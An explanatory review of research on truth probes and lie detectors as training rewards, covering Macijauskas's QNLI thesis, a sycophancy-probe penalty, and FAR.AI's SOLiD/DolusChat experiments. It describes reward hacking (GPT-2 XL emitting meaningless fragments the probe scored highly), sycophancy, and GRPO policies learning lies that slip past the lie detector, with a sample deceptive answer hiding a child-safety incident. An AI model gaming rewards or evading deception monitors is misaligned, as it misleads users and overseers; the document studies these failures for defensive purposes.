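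The random swap also prevents a probe from succeeding just by detecting the word "positive" or a favourable review, because in a balanced dataset, half of the texts that end in "positive" are true and half are false. The probe has to detect whether the label matches the review. Detecting a match is not enough for negated sentences, as the early-layer probes showed, but it is enough for one-word answers to QNLI questions.

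Every false statement made this way attaches a wrong label to a text. None is a popular misconception or a lie told to please a user, so the probe isn't trained to penalise either.

Macijauskas wrote five versions of the template that asks about truthfulness and compared them on a mixture of nine datasets. He chose the second because it gave the VINC probe (the unsupervised eigenvector method) the highest AUROC, 0.663 against 0.661 for the runner-up. Logistic regression scored higher with the first template, 0.862 against 0.837 with the second. He made the choice before he gave up on unsupervised probes, so the final system probably used a slightly worse template than the first.

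### Supervised and unsupervised probes

Before building the reward, Macijauskas checked EleutherAI's probing software against the published results of Burns and colleagues, using the original UnifiedQA model with 11 billion parameters. The accuracy of logistic regression was within four points of the published figure on all nine datasets. CCS was within six points on seven of them, but on AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, its accuracy was 74.2%, compared with the published 92.0%. He attributes the differences to how the software normalises activations. VINC did about as well as CCS and was much faster to fit, so he used it for most of the unsupervised experiments.

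QNLI was already a difficult case. CCS classified 55.8% of its items correctly and VINC 60.9%, compared with 89.9% for logistic regression. After Macijauskas put the texts into his truthfulness template and switched to the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA-v2, the probes had these AUROCs:

| Data | VINC | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets combined | 0.625 | 0.878 |
| IMDB | 0.750 | 0.969 |
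| QNLI | 0.536 | 0.940 |

On QNLI, the unsupervised probe, VINC, was barely better than guessing, and it reached only 0.582 even with a frozen model of 11 billion parameters. Logistic regression improved steadily with model size, from 0.691 on the smallest model to 0.962 on the largest.

The template may be part of VINC's problem. On Amazon product reviews in their ordinary format, VINC had an accuracy of 93.3% with the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA. On the same kind of reviews inside the truthfulness template, its AUROC with the smaller UnifiedQA-v2 was 0.606. The models differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to the template. But logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.970 on the same texts, so the activations contained information that VINC failed to find. Farquhar and colleagues' proof suggests a reason, since a text with one answer inside another has more yes-or-no properties that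 an unsupervised probe could find, such as whether the inner label is "positive".

The supervised probe's AUROC improved with more labels up to about 10,000, then levelled off. It rose from 0.807 with 1,500 QNLI examples to 0.940, but those 1,500 examples also used different prompt wordings, so the added labels may not account for the whole rise. VINC got worse with more data. All these AUROCs are slightly too high because Macijauskas chose the layer for each probe by its score on the test set.

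Macijauskas had a chat model answer 2,048 QNLI questions before any training, then scored its answers with the supervised probe. Correct answers mostly scored near 1 and incorrect ones near 0, but answers other than "Yes" or "No" often received very low or very high rewards. The unsupervised probes did not separate correct from incorrect answers well when tested on IMDB reviews. CCS was the more misleading, since most of its scores were close to 0 or 1 even though they were a poor guide to which answers were correct.

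### Higher rewards without better answers

The first policy was GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Macijauskas trained it with PPO and a KL penalty, as in ordinary RLHF, and tried three combinations of data and probe.

| Training data | Probe | Reward at start | Best reward | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets | VINC | 0.451 | 0.491 | not measured |
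| IMDB | VINC | 0.466 | 0.540 | 52.9% → 53.8% |
| IMDB | Logistic regression | 0.515 | over 0.625 | 52.9% → 51.8% |

The first run never reached a reward of 0.5, the level that corresponds to random guessing among valid answers. The third run had by far the best probe, with an AUROC of 0.969, and the largest rise in reward, yet the policy's accuracy on film reviews fell by about a point. A drop that small could be noise, but the higher reward clearly did not come from better answers.

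Macijauskas found the cause in the policy's outputs. GPT-2 XL wrote fragments such as "Let us know" after a row of underscores, or "Sparse arrays" on a new line, instead of naming the review's sentiment. These fragments are neither true nor false answers, and the probe's training data contained nothing like them, so their scores were arbitrary. PPO still made the high-scoring fragments more frequent. Macijauskas suspects that the supervised probe did more damage than VINC because its scores were more extreme, which pushed the policy harder towards meaningless text.

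An AUROC measured on well-formed answers therefore doesn't measure how well the probe works on a policy that writes something else. The same probe might have worked if GPT-2 XL had answered "positive" or "negative" every time. The policy had to be able to follow the format before training could make its answers more accurate.

### Restricting the policy to two words

Macijauskas then switched to Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models on users' conversations with ChatGPT. He used the 7-billion-parameter versions of v1.3, which is based on the first LLaMA, and v1.5, which is based on Llama 2. Vicuna already did well on film reviews and two other datasets, so further training could improve little there. QNLI was the first dataset he found where it did poorly. The main experiment therefore used QNLI, where Vicuna was weak and the supervised probe was strong, which is close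 to the best case for the method.

To keep the policy's output within the range that the probe could score, he wrote a detailed prompt instructing the model to answer "yes" or "no" and not to repeat the word "Answer". He also limited each response to two tokens. One token would have been enough for either word, but with a one-token limit the trained weights became invalid numbers after the first update, and he could not find out why. The second token was usually a space or a punctuation mark, which the program removed.

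These two measures reduced the number of responses other than "Yes" or "No" but did not eliminate them. The probe sometimes gave such responses high scores, so the policy produced them increasingly often and training became unstable. Macijauskas's third change was to bypass the probe in these cases. The training loop in Macijauskas's October 2023 blog post gives a reward of −1 to any response that is not exactly "Yes" or "No". The probe's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even the lowest-scoring wrong answer earns more than a response in the wrong format.

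This rule made the experiment work, but it also lets the reward rise without any improvement in how the policy judges the questions. Suppose that a tenth of the responses are in the wrong format and that the others score 0.6 on average. The mean reward is then 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.44. If the policy just stops writing invalid responses, the mean rises to 0.6. Only a separate accuracy test can show whether its judgement has improved.

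The rule also limited how far the policy could exploit the probe. The policy could answer only "Yes" or "No", so it could not earn a higher reward through flattering phrases, a confident tone or an answer that left out the difficult part. For each question, the probe gave each of the two answers a score, like a somewhat unreliable answer key. We can therefore infer very little from the good results on QNLI about how the same reward would work with a policy that writes paragraphs.

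To fit the training onto eight graphics processors, Macijauskas used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. The correction to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, two thin matrices of rank 16 together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. He applied corrections only to the query and value weights in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

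### Accuracy before and after training

Macijauskas reports the best run for each version of Vicuna. The average reward peaked at about 0.8 in both. He then tested the saved models on QNLI's validation set, once with the training prompt and once with the evaluation software's standard prompt. He also tested them on four general benchmarks.

| Test | v1.3 before | v1.3 after | v1.5 before | v1.5 after |
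|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, training prompt | 58.3% | 81.2% | 69.0% | 87.0% |
| QNLI, standard prompt | 55.8% | 60.3% | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 47.0% | 48.6% | 49.9% | 51.4% |
| Average of four benchmarks | 55.9% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 58.5% |

With the training prompt, v1.3 gained 22.9 points and v1.5 gained 18.0. (The text of the thesis gives the first gain as 22.3, which doesn't match its table.) These gains are large and very unlikely to be due to random variation.

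With the standard prompt, however, the gains shrink to 4.5 and 2.0 points, although only the wording around the questions and answers differs. If the models had become much better at judging whether a sentence answers a question, most of the improvement should have survived this change. Most of what the policy learned seems instead to have been tied to one prompt. Macijauskas lists this sensitivity among the limitations and puts the figures in an appendix, but they weaken the main claim considerably.

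TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the two versions gained 1.6 and 1.5 points on it. Macijauskas concludes that truthfulness also improved beyond the narrow sense he trained for. This would be surprising, since QNLI contains no misconceptions and the training rewarded only a "Yes" or "No" about a given sentence. The gains are small, they come from one selected run per model, and the thesis gives no margins of error for them. The similar gains in both versions are some evidence that the effect is real. But reinforcement learning on short answers with a different reward might have produced the same effect, so the probe may not be the cause. In his blog post, Macijauskas concedes that many people would not accept TruthfulQA as a good measure of hallucination.

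The benchmark averages support the more modest but still useful conclusion that the training did not damage the chatbot's other abilities. Training it to answer one kind of question with a single word could easily have done so. Scores on ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) and MMLU (general knowledge) stayed the same or rose by up to half a point.

### The collapse

None of the Vicuna runs completed a full pass through the training data. In every run, the LoRA weights eventually became invalid numbers, the model wrote nonsense, and the reward fell to −1. The results above come from checkpoints that Macijauskas saved before this happened, after 32 updates for v1.3 and 64 for v1.5. Each update used 128 prompts, so the two models had processed 4,096 and 8,192 prompts, or about 4% and 9% of the 95,000 available.

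Macijauskas presents the small number of prompts as an advantage, and training was impressively fast, taking one and two hours for the saved models. But he stopped at that number because the runs broke down, so nobody knows whether accuracy would have kept rising, levelled off or started to fall.

The reward crashed together with the quality of the answers, so the breakdown was not overoptimisation and points instead to a numerical fault in the training procedure. Macijauskas found that smaller batches delayed the failure, and he suspects that large ones produced updates too big for PPO. A lower learning rate slowed the improvement without reliably preventing the failure. He did not identify the cause. The collapse is therefore poor evidence against probe rewards, but it also meant that he never observed what happens when a policy trains against a truth probe for a long time.

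### Elicited or transferred knowledge

The thesis's title refers to eliciting latent knowledge from language *reward models*, which is a fair description of the probe's role, since the probe reads out what UnifiedQA-v2 represents as true. Whether the reward also elicited latent knowledge from Vicuna is a separate question. It did if Vicuna already represented the correct answers and the reward taught it to give them. But Vicuna may have been unable to tell which sentences answered which questions and learned this from UnifiedQA-v2, in which case the reward transferred knowledge from one model to the other.

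The frozen model's training history makes transfer plausible. Macijauskas notes that UnifiedQA-v2 had trained on SQuAD, the source of QNLI's questions. Khashabi and colleagues list two editions of SQuAD among the training datasets of the original UnifiedQA, and UnifiedQA-v2 kept both. In the second edition, the model also has to recognise questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. This is nearly the same task as QNLI, which uses a sentence instead of a paragraph.

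The overlap probably goes further than the thesis mentions. UnifiedQA's developers started from T5, and Hugging Face's *Model Card for T5-3B* lists QNLI itself among the labelled tasks in T5's original training mixture. The frozen model had thus probably learned from QNLI's own labels before Macijauskas fitted a probe to it. He then used 10,000 more labelled QNLI examples for the probe. (Some may have been the same ones, since both sets came from the training split.)

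Macijauskas did not consider this overlap a problem, because he evaluated his models on examples that the frozen model had not seen in training. This answers the objection that memorised test questions might have inflated the results, but it does not show where Vicuna's new ability came from. The reinforcement learning prompts also came from QNLI's training split, so the frozen model may already have been trained on the answers to the questions on which it scored Vicuna.

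In the thesis, Macijauskas also compared probes fitted to UnifiedQA, which was trained on 8 datasets, with probes fitted to UnifiedQA-v2, which was trained on 20. The AUROC hardly changed on most datasets, but on QNLI it rose from 0.670 to 0.918. QNLI is not among the 12 additional datasets, and he did not use the truthfulness template for this comparison. Still, the size of the QNLI gain shows that the reward depends on what the frozen model has learned, regardless of what the policy knows.

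Vicuna's final accuracy fits the same explanation. If the probe's raw sums for true and false texts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.940 would correspond to an accuracy of about 86%. After training, the two versions of Vicuna reached 81.2% and 87.0%, close to this estimate of the probe's accuracy. The match is only suggestive, because the probe may have been more accurate on the training questions than on the held-out ones.

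There are also reasons to think that some of the improvement was elicitation. QNLI requires no outside knowledge, because the sentence and the question are both in the prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter chatbot can usually tell whether a sentence states the speed of a turbine. Vicuna may have used the wrong threshold for answering "Yes". For example, a model might assign "Yes" a probability of 0.9 when the sentence contains the answer and 0.7 when it does not. It would answer "Yes" every time and be right on only half of a balanced dataset, even though its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly. A little training would move the threshold to 0.8 and raise its accuracy to 100% without teaching it anything about the sentences. Adjusting the threshold for one prompt would also explain why so little of the gain carried over to another prompt.

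Both explanations could be tested on the untrained Vicuna. The simplest test would be to compute the AUROC of its probability of answering "Yes". If that were already around 0.9, the model had the ability and needed only a better threshold. A second test would be to fit a probe to Vicuna's activations. If the probe did well while the model's answers were close to chance, the knowledge was present but not expressed in the answers. The thesis includes neither test, so the shares of elicitation and transfer remain unknown. Given the evidence above, though, transfer of at least the task's labelling standard seems to me more likely than not.

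Mallen and colleagues avoided this ambiguity. Their probes read the activations of the same "quirky" model whose answers were false, so a successful probe had to draw on information inside that model. A reward built the same way would train Vicuna using a probe that reads the activations of a frozen copy of Vicuna. Macijauskas's five steps allow this. He used UnifiedQA-v2 because it had worked best for Burns and colleagues, whose method was much less accurate on models that write from left to right, as Vicuna does. That was a good reason while he hoped to use unsupervised probes, but a weaker one after he switched to logistic regression.

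The difference matters for supervising models that know more than people do. A separate reward model can transfer only what it has learned. If the policy correctly answers a question that the frozen model gets wrong, the probe gives the correct answer a low reward and training pushes the policy towards the mistake. This rarely happened on QNLI because the smaller model was specialized in the task. A 3-billion-parameter specialist would be a much worse judge of a stronger policy on questions outside its training.

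### Comparisons missing from the thesis

Macijauskas compares each trained model only with the same model before training. The most obvious alternative was supervised fine-tuning, in which Vicuna would learn to imitate the correct answers directly. The labels for this were already available, because fitting the probe took 10,000 labelled examples, more than the 8,192 prompts processed in the longer of the two reported runs. Reinforcement learning with the probe brought Vicuna to 87%, but the thesis doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning on those 10,000 examples would have matched that without the frozen model, the probe or the unstable training.

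A second comparison would have kept PPO and replaced the probe's score with the label, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. QNLI has labels for all 95,000 remaining training questions, so this would have required no new data. It would have shown how much the probe's errors reduced accuracy, and whether the runs also collapsed with a perfect reward. If they had, that would have ruled out the probe as the cause of the collapse.

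The probe may also have been unnecessary. The frozen model, UnifiedQA-v2, is a question-answering system that can answer a QNLI question in words, and a program could have rewarded Vicuna for giving the same answer. The probe is useful only if it is more accurate than the frozen model's own answers, and the thesis does not measure the accuracy of those answers on QNLI.

The thesis also doesn't include a preference-trained reward model, even though it starts from the shortcomings of RLHF, so it can't show that a probe reward makes a policy more truthful than preference training would. QNLI would have been a poor test of this anyway, because the only possible responses are "Yes" and "No". Preferring the better response then means preferring the correct one, and the responses have no politeness or polish that a preference-trained model could reward instead of truth. The supposed advantage of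 a truth probe can appear only when the policy writes answers long enough to be well phrased but false.

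## Probes added to preference-based training (2024 and 2025)

Macijauskas could use a probe as the whole reward because his policy only had to write "Yes" or "No". A chatbot that writes paragraphs must also be clear, relevant and complete, and a truth probe measures none of these. Two later projects kept the preference-trained reward model and used a probe to correct one of its faults. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) fits a probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and subtracts its score from the reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses a lie detector earlier, when labelling the preferences used to train the reward model.

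### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Because people often prefer answers that agree with them, Papadatos and Freedman looked for sycophancy in the reward model's own activations and changed the reward to:

`R̂(t) = R(t) − λ · S(t)`

Here t is the prompt together with the response, R is the reward model's score, S is the probe's sycophancy score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The probe is a logistic regression, but S leaves out the sigmoid, so it is positive for responses that the probe classifies as sycophantic and negative for the others, which receive a bonus.

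Neither R nor S has a natural unit, so λ has to put them on a common scale. The researchers generated 32 comments on each poem in a set, measured how much R and S varied among comments on the same poem, and chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward. For example, if R has a typical standard deviation of 2 and S one of 3, λ is 0.75 × 2 / 3 = 0.5. A flattering comment with R = 3.0 and S = 2.0 then scores 2.0, and a franker one with R = 2.2 and S = −1.0 scores 2.7, so the penalty reverses their order.

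Papadatos and Freedman used only 398 labelled responses to build the probe, and held out a fifth of them for testing. One hundred were multiple-choice answers to opinion questions, where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe fitted only on these would penalise all agreement, even with a user who says that the earth is round. They therefore added 100 answers about whether a film review was positive, which counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong and the assistant repeated the mistake. The other responses were 106 answers to open questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy, and 92 comments on poems. For these longer texts, the probe's input was the average activation over the whole response.

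At layer 16, the probe classified 94% of the held-out responses correctly. On a set of political questions that were not in its training data, it also scored sycophantic answers an average of 2.9 points higher. This is some evidence that it had learned more than the wording of that data.

### Choosing the best of 32 comments

Papadatos and Freedman used the new reward for best-of-N sampling instead of fine-tuning a model on it. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Raising N makes the selection stricter without changing the model's weights. They used responses from the chat model OpenChat-3.5, with N up to 32.

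The researchers measured sycophancy with a test from Sharma and colleagues (2023). A model comments on a poem three times: once without knowing the user's opinion, once after the user says "I really like the poem" and once after the user says "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judges whether each of the last two comments is more positive than the first. If the model ignores the user's opinion, both should be more positive about equally often. For Starling-LM, a chat model that the researchers tested separately, the comment was more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 points.

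The main experiment used 300 poems and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and AI preferences. As N rose, selecting by UltraRM's ordinary score widened the gap, while selecting by the penalised score narrowed it. The paper plots these gaps but does not give their values.

A smaller experiment used 100 poems and Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained only on AI preferences. Its ordinary score already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that the first result contradicts the earlier finding that reward models encourage sycophancy. They suggest that AI preferences contain less of the human bias, or that the model was too small to learn it.

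I am less sure that the selected comments were more honest. The poem comments in the probe's training data closely resemble the test. Praise for a poem the user liked and criticism of one the user disliked were both labeled "sycophantic", while neutral comments were labeled "non-sycophantic". A probe could separate these examples by detecting strong opinions, whether positive or negative. Selecting against strong opinions would make every comment bland, which would close the gap whether or not the poem deserved praise. The experiment didn't measure how useful or accurate the comments were, and the researchers left the trade-off with performance to future work.

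Best-of-N is also a mild test of a reward. If one in 10,000 of a model's responses fools the probe, such a response will be among 32 samples for only about one prompt in 300. Reinforcement learning could make these responses more frequent each time one appeared, so we can't tell from the poem experiments whether the penalty would still work during fine-tuning.

### A dataset of paired lies

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, used reinforcement learning and started from a problem with the preference labels. Someone who compares two answers without checking the facts may prefer a confident lie to an awkward truth, and a reward model trained on such choices will reward lying. Experts could catch the lies, but having them check every answer would cost too much.

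In Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), experts label a small sample of responses as truthful or deceptive. A lie detector trained on this sample then checks the other responses. Experts review the responses it flags, and cheaper labellers, who tend to prefer lies they don't notice, judge the rest.

To test the scheme, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example gives an AI assistant several facts, at least one of them sensitive, followed by a user's question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, the assistant runs an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is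 up 12%.

The researchers count a response as deceptive if the preceding context directly contradicts it. This makes the labels fairly clear, but also makes the task narrower than telling true statements from false ones. The prompt contains the relevant fact, so the task requires no outside knowledge.

The detector was given 5% of the examples, the final evaluation another 5%, and preference training the remaining 90%. The detector is a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's middle-layer activations at the last token. Its AUROC was 0.993. Most truth probes score much lower on unfamiliar data, but this detector was tested on new examples from the dataset it had been fitted to.

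A detector also needs a threshold above which it flags a response. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate (the share of lies flagged) but also the false-positive rate (the share of truthful responses flagged). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught about 68% of the lies, and at 1% it caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of the truthful responses. Every false positive wastes an expert's time, so a developer has a financial reason to choose a lower detection rate.

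### From flags to preferences

No people labelled the preferences in this experiment. A program assigned rewards of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful response and −1 to a detected lie, then drew a preference for each pair at random with this probability:

`P(lie preferred) = e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth))`

For an undetected lie, this gives e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73, so the simulated labeller chooses the lie 73% of the time. For a detected lie, Cundy and Gleave report about 5%, but their formula gives e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹) = 0.12. They may have compared the rewards for an undetected lie and a detected one, which differ by 3 and would give about 5%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from FAR.AI, uses the same rewards and gives 12%. The error doesn't affect the results if the program used the formula.

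The rest of training follows the ordinary RLHF procedure, with GRPO in the last step. The reference model for the KL penalty is the language model after it has learned to imitate the preferred responses. The policy never receives the lie detector's score, so the detector can influence it only through what the reward model has learned from the labels.

### What a lie earns

At first sight the incentive favours honesty. If the detector catches lies with a fixed probability t, a lie earns −1 with probability t and 2 with probability 1 − t:

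`average reward for lying = −1·t + 2·(1 − t) = 2 − 3t`

The truth always receives a reward of 1, so it has the higher average reward once the detection rate t exceeds one third. At a detection rate of 80%, a lie receives −0.4 on average. The reward model learns from the labeller's choices, not the rewards, which raises the break-even point slightly. Averaged over detected and undetected lies, the labeller prefers the lie with probability 0.73 − 0.61t, which falls below one half at a detection rate of about 38%.

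The calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be detected, but t is an average over the lies in DolusChat, and a policy can write different ones. If it learned to write lies that the detector caught only 10% of the time, the average reward for lying would be 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, even though the detector caught 80% of the lies in the dataset. This could happen only if the reward model had learned to give higher scores to lies that the detector would have missed.

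Cundy and Gleave closely examined three of their trained policies, using 100 prompts for each. One was trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which the next part explains. The third and fourth columns of the table are calculated from the formulas above, assuming a fixed t.

| Training method | Detection rate | Average reward for lying | Labels preferring the lie | Policy's answers that were lies |
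|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

In the second row, lying should have earned less than telling the truth, and the labels preferred the truthful response in most pairs. The policy still lied in 93% of its answers, so it can't have been following the average incentive. Almost all its responses scored below the detector threshold used in labelling, which confirms this and shows that training had changed t.

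### Detection rate

With GRPO, the policies became mostly honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of the lies. At lower detection rates, the share of deceptive answers jumped to over 85%. Cundy and Gleave place this jump at a detection rate of 70% or 75% in their main results but nearer 60% in an appendix, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

One reason is the number of undetected lies in the training data. Each of the 58,500 pairs used for preference training contains one lie. At a detection rate of 57%, the detector misses about 25,000 lies, which is plenty for a reward model to learn what they have in common. At 95%, it misses only about 2,900. A better detector therefore lowers the average reward for lying and also gives the reward model fewer examples from which to learn what kinds of lies the detector misses.

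A test with a more informative reward model supports this explanation. The standard reward model was trained only on which response in each pair the labeller preferred, and that choice was partly random. The researchers trained another to predict the assigned reward, so that it learned directly whether a lie had been detected. Although this model represented the labels more accurately, policies trained with it lied more, becoming honest only above a detection rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard model.

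Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains the whole jump. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90%, but the share of undetected lies that the more informative reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%. Reinforcement learning likely contributes, because GRPO keeps making the higher-scoring kind of answer more frequent. Once some lies score slightly above the truth, a policy can therefore go from mostly honest to mostly deceptive.

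### Exploration

DPO, the alternative to GRPO in these experiments, has no separate reward model and draws no samples from the policy. It fits the policy directly to the labelled pairs with a loss that looks much like a reward model's:

`loss = −log σ( β·log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )`

The score r of each response is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Cundy and Gleave used a slightly modified version.

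DPO policies lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and the share rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference from GRPO to exploration. GRPO samples eight new responses to each prompt and scores them all, so if a lie scores highly, the next update makes similar lies more likely. DPO trains on one truthful and one deceptive response to each prompt, neither written by the policy. It can learn that labellers like lies in general, but it has little opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses.

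This explanation is plausible, though the experiment doesn't isolate exploration. GRPO and DPO also differ in their loss functions and in whether they use a separate reward model. A cleaner test would use only GRPO and vary how widely the policy samples. DPO's limited exploration is also a drawback, because methods that sample from the policy usually get better results in ordinary preference training, as Cundy and Gleave note. A developer who chose DPO to make a model more honest might lose some response quality, and DolusChat doesn't measure quality, so it can't show how much.

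### The KL penalty

The strength of the KL penalty (β) mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought GRPO's deception rate close to zero, but with β below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. At a detection rate of about 90%, changing β made much less difference, and DPO policies stayed below 10% deception whatever its value.

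The KL penalty works here because the reference model lies less often than the fully trained GRPO policy would. To write the new kind of lie, the policy has to move away from the reference model, and at a high β the penalty for doing so outweighs the reward. At the lowest β, the answers also became repetitive, reusing the same few phrases and changing only the details. The penalty therefore reduced lying in addition to keeping the text fluent, the purpose people often give for it.

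A penalty for diverging from the reference model can't by itself make a policy more honest than that model, because it only limits how far reinforcement learning moves the policy towards or away from honesty. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a strong penalty and a trusted, honest reference model. They question whether this is practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties.

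They also recommend a detection rate above 90%, a training method with little exploration such as DPO, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. The deceptive GRPO policy in the table suggests why a separate monitor could work. Its lies scored below the labelling threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but raised more false alarms.

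### How honest were the honest policies?

Before any of this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already lied in about 22% of its answers to DolusChat questions. Cundy and Gleave found the figure surprising and checked it by hand. Many of the lies occurred where the prompt said that somebody was forcing the assistant to lie, or where the lie was harmless. The best GRPO policy in the table lies in 8% of its answers, a clear improvement on the original model. A DPO policy that lies in just under 25% of its answers has not improved, but it has not become much worse either, even though it was trained on labels that reward undetected lies.

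All these percentages come from GPT-4o, which judged whether each answer was deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues later compared that judge's instructions with stricter ones, which also count an answer as deceptive if it leaves out important details to mislead the reader. On the same 200 answers from the untrained model, the deception rate was 23.5% with the original instructions and 30.0% with the stricter ones. Across three models, the original and stricter judges disagreed on 81 cases, which a person then labeled. The stricter judge agreed with the person more often for all three models, and its advantage was largest for the policy trained with reinforcement learning. The deception rates from 2025 are therefore probably too low, especially for trained policies, though the stricter judge found the same overall pattern across detection rates.

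A strong KL penalty holds the policy close to the reference model, which may itself lie often. In the follow-up's version of the experiment, at a detection rate of 70%, the reference model lied in 39% of its answers by the original judge's standard and 47% by the stricter one. Cundy and Gleave had found that their reference models didn't lie at a substantial rate. Learning to imitate the preferred responses can evidently make a model less honest before reinforcement learning begins, since some of those responses are lies.

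### Does the detector save expert labour?

Half of the responses in DolusChat are lies, so a good detector sends nearly half of all responses to the experts. Cundy and Gleave consider a case with 120,000 responses in which the detector catches 80% of the lies and flags 1% of the truthful responses. Experts label 6,000 responses to fit the detector and another 48,600 that it flags, for a total of 54,600.

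If the same experts checked 54,600 responses at random, they would catch 45.5% of the lies. Lying would then earn 2 − 3 × 0.455 = 0.64 on average, still less than the truth, so the detector wouldn't be necessary. (The paper's own figure for this case is −0.29, which doesn't follow from its formula, but the conclusion is the same.)

Detectors become worthwhile when lies are rare. Suppose that 10% of the responses are lies and that the developer uses a detector fitted on only 300 lies, which catches 80% of lies with 5% false positives. Experts must label about 3,000 responses to find those 300 lies and then review 15,000 flagged responses. If they instead labeled 18,000 responses chosen at random, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and the average reward for lying would be 1.55, compared with −0.4 with the detector. This comparison again assumes that the policy doesn't learn to avoid detection.

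A variant called SOLiD-Defer removes the experts after the detector has been fitted and gives every flagged response a reward of −1. In the case with 120,000 responses, this avoids the 48,600 expert reviews. But it also punishes truthful responses that the detector flags by mistake, which gives the reward model more information about the detector's errors. In preliminary runs, the policies were mostly honest at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but deception increased again above 90%, where false positives are common. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this increase when they repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model. In their runs, undetected deception settled at roughly 10% to 20% at detection rates of 90% or more, about the same as with expert review.

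### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave trained GRPO policies of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. Size could help or hurt, because larger models gave better detectors but may also give reward models that learn the detector's weaknesses from fewer examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the test to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They trained the policies with a variant of GRPO and adjusted β continuously to hold the KL divergence near 0.15, because a fixed β lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts.

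At a detection rate of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust in both the Llama and Qwen families at detection rates of 80% or more, but for Qwen it was not significant at 70% or less. An answer counted as detected only if the lie detector gave it at least a 99.9% probability of being a lie, so a lower threshold would have caught some of the "undetected" lies.

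Part of the improvement has little to do with the detector. Before training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%, partly because small models invent details that the prompt doesn't contain. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated how much a policy's undetected deception depended on its reference model's undetected deception and how much on the reward model's tendency to score undetected lies above the truth. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, they found no significant difference between the two effects. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models learned the labellers' preference for undetected lies better than smaller ones did, but the larger reference models were honest enough to compensate.

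Honesty at large scale therefore seems to depend on starting with a fairly honest model. The experiments don't include a large model with a strong tendency to lie, which would combine a capable reward model with a bad reference model.

### Detectors fitted on other data

The detector's high accuracy depended on fitting it to DolusChat itself, but developers may have no labelled lies from the task they care about. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore fitted detectors to two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and used those detectors to label DolusChat. MASK contains prompts that pressure a model to deceive. TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple factual statements, half of them false, so a detector fitted to it is an ordinary truth probe.

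After training, the policies had about as little undetected deception as those trained with a DolusChat detector. The difference was in the false positives, for which Hollinsworth and colleagues give these rates at a setting that catches 90% of the lies:

| Detector fitted on | False positives, Llama | False positives, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

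Among 60,000 truthful responses, a false positive rate of 0.3% means 180 unnecessary expert reviews, and a rate of 14% means 8,400. At the Qwen rates, experts would review about half of the truthful responses, so the detector would save little work. The TrueFalseFacts result is still encouraging for truth probes, because a probe fitted on a few hundred plain facts recognised most lies about hotel incidents and company scandals.

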